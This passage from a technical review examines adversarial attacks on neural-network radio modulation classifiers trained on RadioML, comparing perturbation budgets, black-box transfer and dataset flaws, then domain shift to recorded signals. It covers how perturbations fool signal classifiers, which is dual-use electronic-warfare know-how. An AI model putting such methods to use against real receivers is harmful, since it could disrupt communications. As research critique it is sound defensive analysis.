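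The universal perturbation is much less effective than one computed for each window, because the attacker doesn't know the signal in advance. At an SNR of 10 dB, a PSR of −10 dB equals a PNR of 0 dB, and at that strength the per-window attack left no correct labels.

In Sadeghi and Larsson's last test, the attacker also didn't know the classifier's weights or the exact timing. They computed a universal perturbation on a substitute, a fully connected network with five hidden layers and about three million weights. Before applying it to VT-CNN2, they shifted it by a random number of samples, moving any samples pushed off one end of the window to the other end. The shifted perturbation was nearly as damaging as the one made for VT-CNN2 itself. An attacker who repeats a 128-sample perturbation continuously produces this kind of shift, because any window of 128 samples then contains the whole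 pattern from some starting point.

### Attacks through a substitute network

In *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2019) carried out a fuller black-box attack on the same dataset. They trained a convolutional network and an LSTM as targets and treated both as unknown to the attacker. The attacker sends windows to the target, records the labels it returns and trains a fully connected substitute on these pairs, using 10% of the test examples. The attacker then computes perturbations on the substitute and applies those that fool it to the target's inputs.

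For the perturbations they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the weakest perturbation that works instead of using up a fixed budget. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ), with g = max(0, highest score among the other schemes − score of the wanted scheme),

where δ is the perturbation and c sets the balance between the two terms. The second term falls to zero once the wanted scheme has the highest score, and from then on only the perturbation's size matters.

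Usama and colleagues report a 60% drop in performance for both targets. This must be either a relative drop or a figure for strong signals, because an LSTM's accuracy on this dataset averages only about 56% over all SNRs and so can't fall by 60 percentage points. More importantly, they don't state the power of the perturbations, so the result shows that errors carry over from one network to another but not how much power an attacker needs to cause them. The formula also requires every input to lie between 0 and 1. Image pixels can meet this condition, but I/Q samples are often negative, and the paper doesn't describe any rescaling.

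The related paper *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* extended the test to older kinds of classifier. It computed Carlini–Wagner perturbations on a network with four dense hidden layers and tested them on nearest-neighbour, support-vector, naive Bayes and linear discriminant classifiers, a decision tree, a random forest and two boosted ensembles. It describes these methods as "equally vulnerable". The decision tree failed even though it has no useful gradient of its own. The paper doesn't give the perturbation power either, and the classifiers worked on I/Q samples, so the result doesn't extend to classifiers based on cumulants.

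Other results suggest that perturbations transfer between networks less reliably. In a MATLAB experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that FGSM, PGD and universal perturbations all did less damage to a GoogLeNet than to the network used to compute them. The universal perturbation lost the least effectiveness. This fits Sadeghi and Larsson's nearly unchanged result, which was also for a universal perturbation, but their result may not apply to perturbations computed for each window.

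An attack's effect also depends on the type of input the classifier takes. In *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020) trained one convolutional network on I/Q samples and another on the same signals converted to frequency components. An attack computed on the I/Q network lowered that network's accuracy by 75 percentage points but the frequency network's by only 22, from 99.19% to 76.81%. The attacker in this test didn't know about the frequency network. An attacker who did could target it directly by calculating gradients through the conversion, which is a fixed linear operation.

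These findings bear on an objection to white-box attacks. *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) calls it unrealistic to assume that a transmitter knows an eavesdropper's network perfectly, and argues that such an attack would fail against several eavesdroppers with different models. The first point is sound, but the second is too strong if the eavesdroppers use similar networks trained on similar I/Q data, since many errors would then carry over between them. It is more convincing if their receivers process the signal differently.

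### Forcing a chosen label

Most of these attacks aim for any wrong label, but an attacker may want a particular one, for example to pass off a military signal as a common civilian type. Bair and colleagues examined such targeted attacks in 2019 and, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, found them limited even in white-box conditions.

Forcing a classifier to output a chosen label usually takes more power than causing just any error. Suppose a QPSK window gets a score of 4 for QPSK, 3 for 8PSK and 0 for AM-DSB, and that the amplitude needed to close the gap between two scores is proportional to the gap. Changing the label to 8PSK means closing a gap of 1, while changing it to AM-DSB means closing a gap of 4, which takes four times the amplitude and sixteen times the power, or 12 dB more. Real networks aren't this regular, but an attacker who accepts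 any error can always pick the nearest wrong label. Sadeghi and Larsson's algorithm picks that label, so its low power requirement doesn't apply to an attacker who needs a specific result.

In an untargeted attack, the network's decision boundaries determine which wrong label a signal gets. Sahay and colleagues found that their untargeted attacks made the classifier label most signals as PAM4. Accuracy counts all such errors equally, but their consequences for an eavesdropper differ. Mistaking 16-QAM for 64-QAM still reveals the signal's family, while mistaking it for speech could lead an operator to ignore it.

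### Convolutional, recurrent and transformer targets

Comparing the vulnerability of two designs requires attacking both with the same budget on the same signals. Sahay and colleagues came close to this in 2020. They used windows from 2016.10B at 18 dB, limited to four schemes (CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK), and trained each of four designs twice, once on I/Q samples and once on frequency components. They generated the perturbations using the I/Q version of each design. The gains in the table show how many percentage points higher the frequency version scored than the I/Q version under these attacks, averaged over a range of attack strengths.

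| Network | Clean accuracy, I/Q | Clean accuracy, frequency | Average gain, single-step attack | Average gain, iterated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92.25% | 92.42% | 10.77 | 12.99 |
| Convolutional | 98.92% | 99.19% | 38.32 | 42.16 |
| LSTM | 93.78% | 92.67% | 20.61 | 27.31 |
| Convolutional with LSTM | 98.28% | 99.03% | 13.26 | 27.33 |

At full strength, the single-step attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on I/Q samples from 98.92% to 23.58%, and the iterated attack lowered it to 20.56%. Guessing among four schemes would give 25%. Ordinary noise can't reliably push accuracy below that level, but an attack can because it alters each window to move the network's output away from the correct answer.

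The gains don't rank the four designs by vulnerability, because a small gain can mean either that the attack barely hurt the I/Q version or that it hurt the frequency version almost as badly. If each frequency network was no more accurate under attack than on clean signals, the gains imply that the convolutional I/Q network averaged at most 61% under the single-step attack and the LSTM at most 72%. Because these are only upper limits, either of the two could have been more accurate under attack.

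The attack's power is also uncertain. Sahay and colleagues give the maximum as 2% additional power, which is a PNR of about 1 dB at 18 dB SNR. But their formula multiplies a gradient of length one by 0.02, which gives a perturbation with only 0.04% of the window's energy and a PNR of about −16 dB. The code may well follow the formula, because their iterated attack takes ten steps of up to 0.002, for a total length of at most 0.02. If it does, the network is far more fragile than the 2% figure suggests.

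In a cruder comparison, Usama and colleagues computed perturbations on one substitute model and used them against both a convolutional network and an LSTM. Accuracy fell by 60% for both, which is some evidence that a recurrent design does not protect a classifier.

In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) used PGD to attack a large and a small version of the same transformer design, with 801,675 and 230,699 parameters. Both were trained adversarially, which means attacked signals were mixed into the training data to make the networks harder to fool.

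| PNR | Large transformer | Compact transformer |
|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| −20 dB | 82.2% | 74.54% |
| −10 dB | 63.1% | 50.79% |

At −30 dB the perturbation has a thousandth of the noise power, so most of the 7.5-point gap there probably reflects a difference in clean accuracy. The gap grows to 12.3 points at −10 dB, which suggests that the compact network is also somewhat more fragile. Even the large network loses 23 points between −30 and −10 dB despite its training to resist attacks, so attention doesn't make a classifier immune. It is unclear whether attention makes a classifier more or less robust than convolution does, because these scores come from trained defences and can't be fairly compared with those of an undefended VT-CNN2.

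### Baselines from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly assume this weakness and test defences against it. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) includes an undefended baseline, a classifier trained on clean signals from 2016.10A and tested on attacked signals from 2018.01A, using seven schemes that appear in both. The attacks came from substitute networks. The classifier's accuracy was 20.4%, compared with 14.3% for both random guessing and an untrained classifier.

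The attack is only one cause of this baseline's poor result, which looks as bad as the earlier ones. The test signals also came from a different simulator, so some of the loss would probably have occurred without an attack. The comparison doesn't include a result for the same classifier on unattacked 2018 signals. The next table lists this figure alongside the other undefended ones.

| Source | Target and signals | Perturbation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
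|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson | VT-CNN2, 2016.10A | Computed for each window, PNR about 0 dB | – | 0% |
| Sadeghi and Larsson | VT-CNN2, 2016.10A | Universal, PSR −10 dB | – | About half the clean accuracy |
| Usama and colleagues | Convolutional network and LSTM, 2016.10A | Made on a substitute, power not stated | – | 60% lower |
| Sahay and colleagues | Convolutional network, four schemes of 2016.10B at 18 dB | Single-step, stated as 2% of power | 98.92% | 23.58% |
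| Sahay and colleagues | The same | Iterated, same budget | 98.92% | 20.56% |
| Owfi and colleagues | Trained on 2016.10A, tested on seven schemes of 2018.01A | Made on substitutes | – | 20.4% |

An undefended network fails badly in every row, but the rows don't form a trend over time. The number of modulation schemes, the noise level, the attacker's knowledge and the budget all change from one row to the next.

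Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, tested seven attacks at several strengths on a residual network with six blocks, using all 24 schemes of 2018.01A at 10 dB. They mainly compared adversarial training with a second network that cleans each window before classification. DeepFool moves a window towards the nearest decision boundary in repeated steps. Under its strongest setting, accuracy was 30.16% with adversarial training and 60.12% with the cleaning network. Under the strongest Carlini–Wagner setting, the figures were 32.12% and 61.25%. Under PGD, accuracy with the cleaning network was only 42.30% at the weakest setting and 37.10% at the strongest, compared with 70.00% on clean signals.

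An undefended version would presumably do worse, which is consistent with the earlier results. But defended scores depend heavily on whether the attacker knows about the defence. Zhang and colleagues tested an older defence that uses a second network to detect perturbed signals. Its designers had attacked only the classifier. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker account for the detector too, its accuracy was 10%. In Liu and colleagues' results, AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks, does less damage than plain PGD. This is unusual and may mean that they computed the perturbations against the classifier alone.

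Some papers on defences also define accuracy differently. Zhang and colleagues count a perturbed window as a success if the receiver either labels it correctly or rejects it as suspicious. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) likewise aims either to classify a signal or to detect the attack. Rejection is useful because the receiver can switch to another method, but it doesn't tell an operator the modulation. Accuracy that counts rejections as successes can't be compared directly with the accuracy of an undefended classifier, which has to name a modulation every time.

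### Conditions common to the experiments

All the attacks on RadioML described here used simulated signals, or largely simulated ones in the case of 2018.01A. Some papers obscure this. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write of "real radio signals", but their data are the windows of 2016.10A, which came entirely from GNU Radio. An attack on simulated signals can reveal a real flaw in a network, but the attack's exact strength depends partly on how the data were made.

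The researchers also added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input, after all the simulated fading and noise, so it never passed through a channel itself, even though they often cite battlefield uses as motivation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a direct-access scenario. An exception is *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, in which Kim and colleagues (2020) modelled the fading between attacker and receiver.

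Finally, the attacker either had the network or could easily imitate it. In the white-box tests, the attacker had the weights. In Usama and colleagues' test, the attacker could query the target on windows from the same dataset. Owfi and colleagues write that an attacker rarely has access to the target in practice, yet they trained all eleven of their substitute designs on labelled RadioML data, including the 2018 data for the attacks on 2018 signals. A substitute trained on signals from the same simulator, with the same scaling and window length, is likely to have many of the same weaknesses as the target. An attacker facing an unknown military receiver would have to guess the training signals, scaling and window length, and none of the black-box results above measures how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack.

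## How do the datasets' flaws affect the measured robustness?

Some of RadioML's flaws make a classifier look easier to fool than it is, and others make it look harder. Few experiments have changed the data while keeping the attack the same, so most of these effects must be calculated or inferred. In the table, "measured" means an experiment shows the effect, "calculated" means it follows from the dataset's settings, and "inferred" means it is plausible but untested.

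| Flaw or design choice | Effect on the classifier's apparent robustness | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive SNR labels at half the true decibel value (2016 data) | Looks more fragile when the budget is a PNR | Calculated |
| Noise counted over the whole sampled band | Looks more fragile when the budget is a PNR | Calculated |
| Many windows too noisy to classify | Looks less fragile in averages over all SNRs | Calculated |
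| Nearly identical AM-DSB and wideband FM windows | Looks more fragile | Inferred |
| Closely spaced schemes such as 16-QAM and 64-QAM | Looks more fragile | Calculated for an ideal receiver |
| Windows stored with their noise already added | Looks more fragile | Measured on 2018.01A |
| Short windows | Looks less fragile | Measured on other simulated signals |
| One simulated channel for all schemes, overlapping windows | Looks more fragile to attacks through a substitute | Inferred |
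| Very little rotation within a window | Probably looks more fragile | Inferred |

### How strong is a perturbation "below the noise"?

Suppose a window has a total SNR of 10 dB and the perturbation has a PSR of −20 dB. The PNR is then −10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the noise power. This is well within the 0 dB limit that Sadeghi and Larsson set for quasi-imperceptible perturbations.

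A digital RadioML signal fills only about a sixth of the sampled band, so an SNR of 10 dB over the full band is about 18 dB within the signal's band. If the perturbation lies entirely in the signal's band, a PNR of −10 dB over the full band becomes −2 dB in-band, so the perturbation has 63% of the noise power there.

*On Deep Learning Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Raw I/Q Data* (Snoap, Popescu and Spooner, 2023) also estimates a gap of about 8 dB, but for CSPB.ML signals, so its estimate doesn't confirm the one for RadioML.

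A perturbation spread evenly over the sampled band would keep its PNR of −10 dB at every frequency, but five sixths of its power would lie outside the signal's band. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) point out in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* that receivers normally filter out such interference. After an ideal filter, the PSR would be about −28 dB instead of −20 dB. The published budget therefore makes the attack look more effective than it is in both cases, because the perturbation is either more conspicuous than its PNR suggests or partly removed by the filter.

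The error in the 2016 noise labels makes a larger difference. A window labelled 10 dB has a true SNR of 20 dB, so a researcher who calculates the noise power from the label overestimates it tenfold.

| How the SNR is read for a window labelled 10 dB | SNR | PSR | PNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label as given, whole band | 10 dB | −20 dB | −10 dB |
| Label as given, signal's band | 18 dB | −20 dB | −2 dB |
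| Label corrected, whole band | 20 dB | −20 dB | 0 dB |
| Label corrected, signal's band | 28 dB | −20 dB | 8 dB |

In the last row, a perturbation described as a tenth of the noise is about six times as strong as the noise around the signal. The discrepancy grows with the SNR label. At 18 dB, the level that Sahay and colleagues chose, a stated PNR of 5 dB corresponds to a true PNR of 23 dB. Claims that perturbations on the 2016 data are weaker than the noise are therefore unreliable at high SNR. The PSR and the number of misclassified windows stay the same, so an attacker needs no more power relative to the signal than the papers report.

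For the 2018 data, the correction may be in the opposite direction. Snoap and colleagues interpret the labels as total SNR. If the labels are Es/N0 instead, as O'Shea and colleagues' 2017 paper suggests, the true PNR at eight samples per symbol is 9 dB lower than the PNR calculated by treating them as total SNR.

### What averages over all SNRs hide

Half of the SNR steps in 2016.10A lie below 0 dB, where a classifier has little accuracy to lose. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of windows correctly in the upper half and 30% in the lower half, for an average of 60%. If an attack makes it mislabel every window in the upper half but has no effect on the lower half, the average falls to 15%. The classifier seems to have kept a quarter of its accuracy, but it now fails on every signal clear enough to be useful. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* instead plots accuracy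 against SNR, and its curves show that the drop in accuracy grows as the SNR rises.

In *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) report averages of this kind for 2018.01A. They attacked two networks with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, limiting how much each number in the window could change.

| PSR | Residual network | VT-CNN2 variant |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60.8% | 45.2% |
| −25 dB | 24.6% | 9.9% |
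| −20 dB | 17.7% | 5.1% |
| −15 dB | 10.6% | 2.0% |

Under attack at −20 dB, Maroto and colleagues' residual network loses 43 points of accuracy on average. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux measured 88% accuracy for a similar network on signals at 0 dB and above, which cover 16 of the release's 26 SNR steps. If Maroto and colleagues' network did equally well on these strong signals before the attack, it averaged about 17% at the other ten steps. Its accuracy on strong signals under attack would then be between 18% (if the attack had no effect on weak signals) and 29% (if it left no weak signal correctly labelled). The loss on strong signals would therefore be about 59 to 70 points, well above the reported average.

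Many papers avoid this dilution by testing at a single SNR. Liu and colleagues use only 10 dB, as do Zhang and colleagues, and *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) uses 18 dB. These results don't measure robustness at lower SNRs.

Sahay and colleagues tested defences at SNRs from −20 to 18 dB while holding the PNR at 5 dB. Accuracy fell at SNRs below 2 dB, which they attribute to poor signal quality. But a fixed PNR also makes the perturbation stronger relative to the signal as the SNR falls. The PSR in decibels is the PNR minus the SNR, so it rises from −13 dB at an SNR of 18 dB to 3 dB at 2 dB and 25 dB at −20 dB, where the perturbation has about 300 times the signal's power. The test therefore can't separate the effect of noise from that of a stronger perturbation.

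### Schemes that a weak signal can really merge

An adversarial perturbation is supposed to change the classifier's prediction without changing the signal's correct label. Maroto and colleagues found two pairs of schemes in 2016.10A for which this may not hold: AM-DSB and wideband FM, and 16-QAM and 64-QAM. When they trained a VT-CNN2 variant on signals attacked at a PSR of −20 dB, its accuracy on clean signals fell most on these pairs. They attribute the problem with the first pair to errors in generating the data. For the second, the trained network gave both schemes the same label, and they suspect that the perturbation actually turns one scheme into the other.

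Some of the measured fragility between 16-QAM and 64-QAM is unavoidable because their constellations are so close together. At unit average power, moving every 16-QAM symbol to the nearest 64-QAM point takes a perturbation with 3.9% of the signal's power, or a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −14 dB. Moving every symbol halfway takes a quarter of that power, or −20 dB. At the strength used in the experiment, the symbols would be about equally close to both constellations, even for a receiver with no noise and perfect knowledge of the signal's phase and gain. The 2018 release has many additional dense schemes. Maroto and colleagues propose setting a different PSR limit for each modulation.

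The datasets' flaws don't account for the networks' vulnerability in general. Before adversarial training, the same attack made the network mistake BPSK for PAM4. Moving BPSK symbols halfway to the nearest PAM4 points takes a PSR of about −15 dB, so an ideal receiver would still recognise BPSK at −20 dB. The two doubtful pairs also make up only four of the eleven schemes, or 36% of the windows. Sadeghi and Larsson's per-window attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the network must have misclassified the other seven schemes too.

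### Stored noise and short windows

RadioML stores only signal windows that already contain noise. In a real receiver, much of the noise is added after the perturbation arrives. Maroto and colleagues approximated this by adding more noise, 20 dB below the signal, after the perturbation. At a PSR of −20 dB, the residual network's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 25.1% and the VT-CNN2 variant's from 5.1% to 6.9%. The usual procedure, which adds no noise after the perturbation, therefore exaggerates the attack's effect, though not by much in this test.

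Noise doesn't reliably undo a perturbation either. Flowers and colleagues examined individual signals at a PSR of −10 dB. On average, the network labelled a BPSK signal correctly again when the noise had half the perturbation's power, but a QPSK signal remained misclassified.

Short windows have the opposite bias. Flowers and colleagues trained three copies of a network on their own simulated signals from five modulation schemes, using windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. They then added an attack directly to the input. Without the attack, the longest window gave the highest accuracy. The 256-sample network overtook it once the PSR rose above −55 dB, and above −15 dB the ranking reversed completely. At a given power, a longer window lets in more total energy from both the attacker and the signal. Results for 128 samples may therefore understate how fragile a receiver with a longer window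 would be.

### Do substitutes resemble their targets too closely?

*Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) points out that attacks through a substitute model commonly assume that the substitute and the target receive inputs with the same distribution. Adesina and colleagues write that, in practice, the substitute's effectiveness depends strongly on the attacker's own channel.

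The 2016 RadioML data may make the two networks even more alike. Boegner and colleagues raise the risk that networks learn to compensate for the simulated channel that all modulations share. If both networks do this, a perturbation that exploits the compensation will work on both, and the attack will seem to transfer better than it would between networks trained in different places.

Random splits may add to the similarity. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) trains on only half of 2016.10A to reduce the effect of the dataset's overlapping windows. But each window overlaps two neighbours, so if the split is random, 75% of test windows still have at least one neighbour in the training set. With 70% of the data used for training, as in several of these studies, the figure is 91%. The overlap can raise clean accuracy and so make the fall in accuracy under attack look larger.

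Even so, sharing data doesn't guarantee that attacks transfer. In Sahay and colleagues' tests on the 2016 data, a network combining convolutional and LSTM layers lost almost no accuracy to perturbations computed on three other designs, as long as the stated PNR was at most 1 dB.

Owfi and colleagues trained one set of substitutes on each release. They could have tested directly how much of the transfer depends on shared data by using both sets to attack a target trained on the 2018 release.

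### What missing rotation might teach a network

A network that always receives signals at the same phase can rely on features that a random phase would destroy. Maroto and colleagues simulated a set of digital signals with noise as the only distortion, so BPSK and PAM4 had almost no quadrature component. They then computed a perturbation to make an adversarially trained network more confident that a BPSK signal was BPSK. The perturbation reduced the scatter in the quadrature component but not in the in-phase one, apparently because the network identified these schemes by their nearly empty quadrature component. In a receiver with an unknown phase, BPSK would appear in both components and this cue would disappear.

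The 2016 RadioML data probably suffer less from this problem because the phase varies between windows, but their frequency offsets are tiny. Larger offsets might force a network to use more robust features, but they could also leave it with finer distinctions that take less power to disrupt. Flowers and colleagues' own signals had offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate, enough to rotate the phase by more than one full turn in 128 samples. Those signals also differed from 2016.10A in modulation schemes and noise levels, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of the offsets.

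### One attack on two datasets

Sahay and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They trained the same four designs on 2016 and 2018 signals labelled 18 dB, using four modulation schemes from each release. The 2016 schemes were CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK. The 2018 schemes were on-off keying, 8-level amplitude-shift keying, BPSK and FM. They shortened each 2018 window from 1,024 samples to 128. They call the 2016 data 2016.10A, but their 6,000 windows per scheme at one SNR match 2016.10B. The table shows accuracy on I/Q samples under a single-step gradient attack, with the PNR they reported.

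| Data and network | No attack | −10 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, convolutional | 99.19% | – | – | 39.14% | – |
| 2018, convolutional | 99.59% | 99.22% | 95.20% | 85.64% | 43.81% |
| 2018, fully connected | 99.35% | 98.82% | 88.03% | 66.27% | 51.74% |
| 2018, LSTM | 98.58% | 69.40% | 69.48% | 63.67% | 54.19% |
| 2018, convolutional with LSTM | 99.59% | 94.71% | 58.74% | 37.23% | 25.87% |

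At 5 dB, the convolutional network scored 46.5 points higher on the 2018 signals than on the 2016 signals. It took about 5 dB more perturbation to bring its accuracy on the 2018 signals close to the 2016 level. With frequency components as input, the hybrid of convolutional and LSTM layers was also more accurate under attack on the 2018 signals. Its accuracy fell to 57.53% on them under an iterated attack, and to 31.03% on the 2016 signals under the single-step attack, which is normally weaker.

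Sahay and colleagues conclude that attacks are less potent on the 2018 dataset. That conclusion is too strong, because the two sets have none of their four schemes in common. CPFSK and GFSK are closely related, whereas FM and on-off keying in the 2018 set look very different, so the 2018 classes may be easier to separate. Reducing the windows also changed how many symbols the network received. At 5 dB, the 2018 networks range from 37% to 86%, so a gap for one design is weak evidence about the data.

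Other studies use two datasets but don't provide a cleaner comparison. Maroto and colleagues show only confusion matrices at 0 dB and above for 2016.10A and averages over all SNRs for 2018.01A. Zhang and colleagues test their vision transformer on 2016.10A and on RDL2021.12, which has Rician fading and impulsive noise, but they reduce the impulsive noise before classification.

None of these studies attacks the same modulation schemes in both RadioML and either Sig53 or recorded signals, so the bias from each flaw remains unmeasured. A direct test would generate the same schemes repeatedly, correcting one error at a time, and attack the same network design at the same PSR each time.

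### Would better data remove the weakness?

Gradient attacks also fool networks trained on real photographs, which is convincing evidence that the weakness would survive correction of RadioML's errors. The attacker's main advantage over random noise comes from the network's large number of inputs, and correcting the fading or the labels doesn't change that number.

Attacks also work on signals from outside RadioML. Flowers and colleagues' attack succeeded on signals with random bits and substantial frequency offsets. Maroto and colleagues used their own signals, which had no simulated fading that examples could share. A normally trained network labelled one of these, a QPSK signal, as BPSK after a perturbation that barely moved its symbols, while an adversarially trained network resisted a perturbation of equal power that moved them further. The error came from how the first network had learned,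 although a single signal is only an illustration. Researchers have also moved on to other datasets. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) trains the classifier it tries to defend on TorchSig signals.

But an engineer also needs to know how much power an attack takes. In free space, received power falls with the square of distance, so if an attack needs 5 dB more power than estimated from a dataset, a transmitter of fixed power must be at about 56% of the estimated distance to succeed.

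The choice of dataset can also change which defence looks worthwhile. On the 2016 signals, Sahay and colleagues raised accuracy under an iterated attack from 22.23% to 47.86% by adding noisy copies of the signals to the training data, and to 90.53% with an ensemble of different networks. On the 2018 signals, training with noisy copies did about as well as no defence, and the ensemble did no better than a simpler method that first compresses the signal.

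## Do classifiers trained on synthetic signals recognise received ones?

Networks trained on RadioML usually do badly on signals from other simulators or from real antennas. But one network trained only on simulated shortwave signals identified up to 95% of real ones. A domain shift is a difference between the signals used to train a classifier and the signals it receives in use. Engineers measure its effect by training a classifier on one set of clean signals and testing it on another.

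### From one simulator to another

Snoap and colleagues used six schemes that appear in both RadioML 2018.01A and the independently generated CSPB.ML.2018: BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16-QAM, 64-QAM and 256-QAM. They cut each long CSPB signal into 32 windows of 1,024 samples, the length RadioML uses, and scaled all windows to the same power. They then trained a residual network and a plain convolutional network on each dataset. The networks trained on RadioML labelled only about 20% of the CSPB signals correctly, whatever the SNR, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing among six schemes.

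Noise explains little of this failure, because accuracy on the CSPB signals did not improve as the SNR rose. These signals were fairly noisy, with total SNRs of up to about 4 dB, but a network's accuracy on RadioML climbs steeply as the SNR approaches that level.

Training on the CSPB signals and testing on RadioML worked better. Above a total SNR of about 0 dB, accuracy levelled off at around 50% for the residual network and 60% for the convolutional one, but it differed sharply between schemes. Of the six schemes, the residual network still recognised BPSK, QPSK and 256-QAM, and the convolutional network recognised those three and 8PSK.

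Training on the CSPB signals probably transferred better because they vary more in symbol rate, pulse shape, frequency offset and power. Symbol rate, which caused the networks to fail in the RML22 tests, may matter most, because the CSPB symbols last from 1 to 23 samples.

The test shows that networks depend heavily on the dataset they were trained on. It doesn't measure how they would perform on signals from a real antenna, because both datasets are simulated, apart from any recordings in 2018.01A.

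Snoap's thesis contains a better-controlled experiment, because its two datasets come from the same source and contain the same eight modulation schemes. The experiment fed I/Q signals of 32,768 samples to a capsule network, which is a convolutional network with a separate branch for each modulation. The table shows the network's accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on CSPB.ML.2018 | Tested on CSPB.ML.2022 |
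|---|---|---|
| CSPB.ML.2018 | 93.7% | 27.9% |
| CSPB.ML.2022 | 26.2% | 97.5% |

Guessing would give 12.5%. The two datasets' symbol rates cover largely the same range, but their carrier frequency offsets don't overlap, so the offsets are the likelier cause of the sharp drop in accuracy. The scores on the diagonal may be slightly too high, because these versions of the files appear to predate Spooner's correction of the repeated signal parameters.

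Snoap then trained the same design on a mixture of the two datasets, and it reached 94.5% accuracy on held-out signals from the mixture. One network can therefore learn both ranges of offsets, but it apparently can't generalise to offsets absent from its training signals.

### From a simulator to an antenna

O'Shea and colleagues tested their residual network on signals sent over the air between two software radios in a laboratory, in the 900 MHz band. They recorded 1.44 million windows covering all 24 schemes, at an SNR of roughly 10 dB. A network trained on 80% of these recordings labelled 95.6% of the rest correctly. Networks trained on simulated signals scored between 84% and 96% in simulation, but between 64% and 80% on the recordings.

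The midpoints of those two ranges are 18 points apart. This is a fairly mild test of domain shift, because the same modulators produced the simulated and the transmitted signals. Only the hardware and the channel changed, and the channel was easy because the radios were almost next to each other, their oscillators were very stable, and reflections from the room were weak. The best network was trained with only slight simulated tuning errors. Networks trained with harsher distortions did significantly worse on these recordings, presumably because they were trained for conditions that didn't occur in the laboratory.

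Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026), in *CorteXforge*, report a much larger drop. They recorded the ModForge dataset by sending the same 24 schemes between four software radios near 2.45 GHz, with the radios taking turns as the receiver. The dataset contains nearly three million windows of 1,024 samples, labelled automatically by the script that controlled the transmitters.

Their convolutional network, with 4.9 million parameters, averaged 61.4% on 2018.01A and exceeded 90% at high SNR. On ModForge, the same network scored 23.2%, well above the 4.2% that guessing would give, but it assigned many schemes to a small group of labels. Accuracy again did not clearly improve as the SNR rose, so Joly and colleagues conclude that added noise can't explain the drop in accuracy.

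The two averages may cover different mixes of noise levels, because ModForge's SNRs are estimates of the in-band SNR at the receiver. Differences in the waveforms could also make the gap between simulation and reception look larger than it is. ModForge's signals didn't come from RadioML's generator, so their symbol rates and pulse shapes may differ from RadioML's, and such differences reduce accuracy even between simulators. O'Shea and colleagues' smaller loss suggests that antennas and hardware alone need not reduce accuracy by nearly 40 points.

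The second possible cause is the unconfirmed error in 2018.01A's list of class names. A wrong list wouldn't affect the 61.4%, but on ModForge it would cause correctly recognised signals to be counted as errors, even at high SNR. Joly and colleagues don't mention checking the list. The problem probably didn't affect Snoap and colleagues' test, because their networks' confusions on RadioML resembled those O'Shea and colleagues had published.

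All of ModForge's signals come from one 180-square-metre room, which is shielded from outside transmissions and partly absorbs reflections. Joly and colleagues acknowledge that the room has no uncontrolled transmitters, little outside interference and no movement. A receiver outdoors could face a larger shift than the one they measured.

*Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Radio Frequency Systems* (Clark, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) used signals recorded in conditions closer to those in the field. Two software radios in weatherproof enclosures exchanged signals at a Virginia Tech farm over four months in 2018. Filtering left about 2.4 million windows for each of ten classes, one of them noise alone. Clark and colleagues trained CLDNNs on simulated signals and tested them on these recordings, in tasks with three, five and ten classes.

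The networks learned the simulated signals easily. On the recordings, their accuracy was generally no more than twice that of guessing, or 67% with three classes, 40% with five and 20% with ten. The three-class task only required them to tell BPSK, QPSK and noise apart.

These simulated signals varied in SNR, frequency offset and sampling rate relative to the signal's bandwidth, which imitated errors in how a receiver isolates a signal. In one version, Clark and colleagues chose the ranges themselves, and in another they drew the values from the distribution measured in the recordings. In relative terms, using the measured values raised average accuracy on the recordings by 5% with three classes and 8% with five but lowered it by about 5% with ten, so realistic values for these three settings were clearly not enough.

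Clark and colleagues attribute the remaining failure to the simulator leaving out everything between the transmitter's digital-to-analog converter and the receiver's analog-to-digital converter, including the radios' electronics and the path through the air. They didn't add these effects to the simulation to test this explanation.

I/Q imbalance is one effect in that gap. Clark and Michaels (2022), in *Quantifying and Extrapolating Data Needs in Radio Frequency Machine Learning*, give a model of it in which the fault adds a weak mirror image of the signal's spectrum. If one of the I and Q channels amplifies the signal g times as much as the other, and their phases are off by φ, the image's amplitude relative to the signal is

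|1 − g e^(−jφ)| / |1 + g e^(jφ)|.

With a gain mismatch of 1 dB (g = 1.12) and no phase error, this ratio is 0.058, so the image is about 25 dB weaker than the signal. The values of g and φ differ between radios and drift over time. A network trained on signals with perfectly matched channels gets no examples of the image.

### A simulated training set that worked

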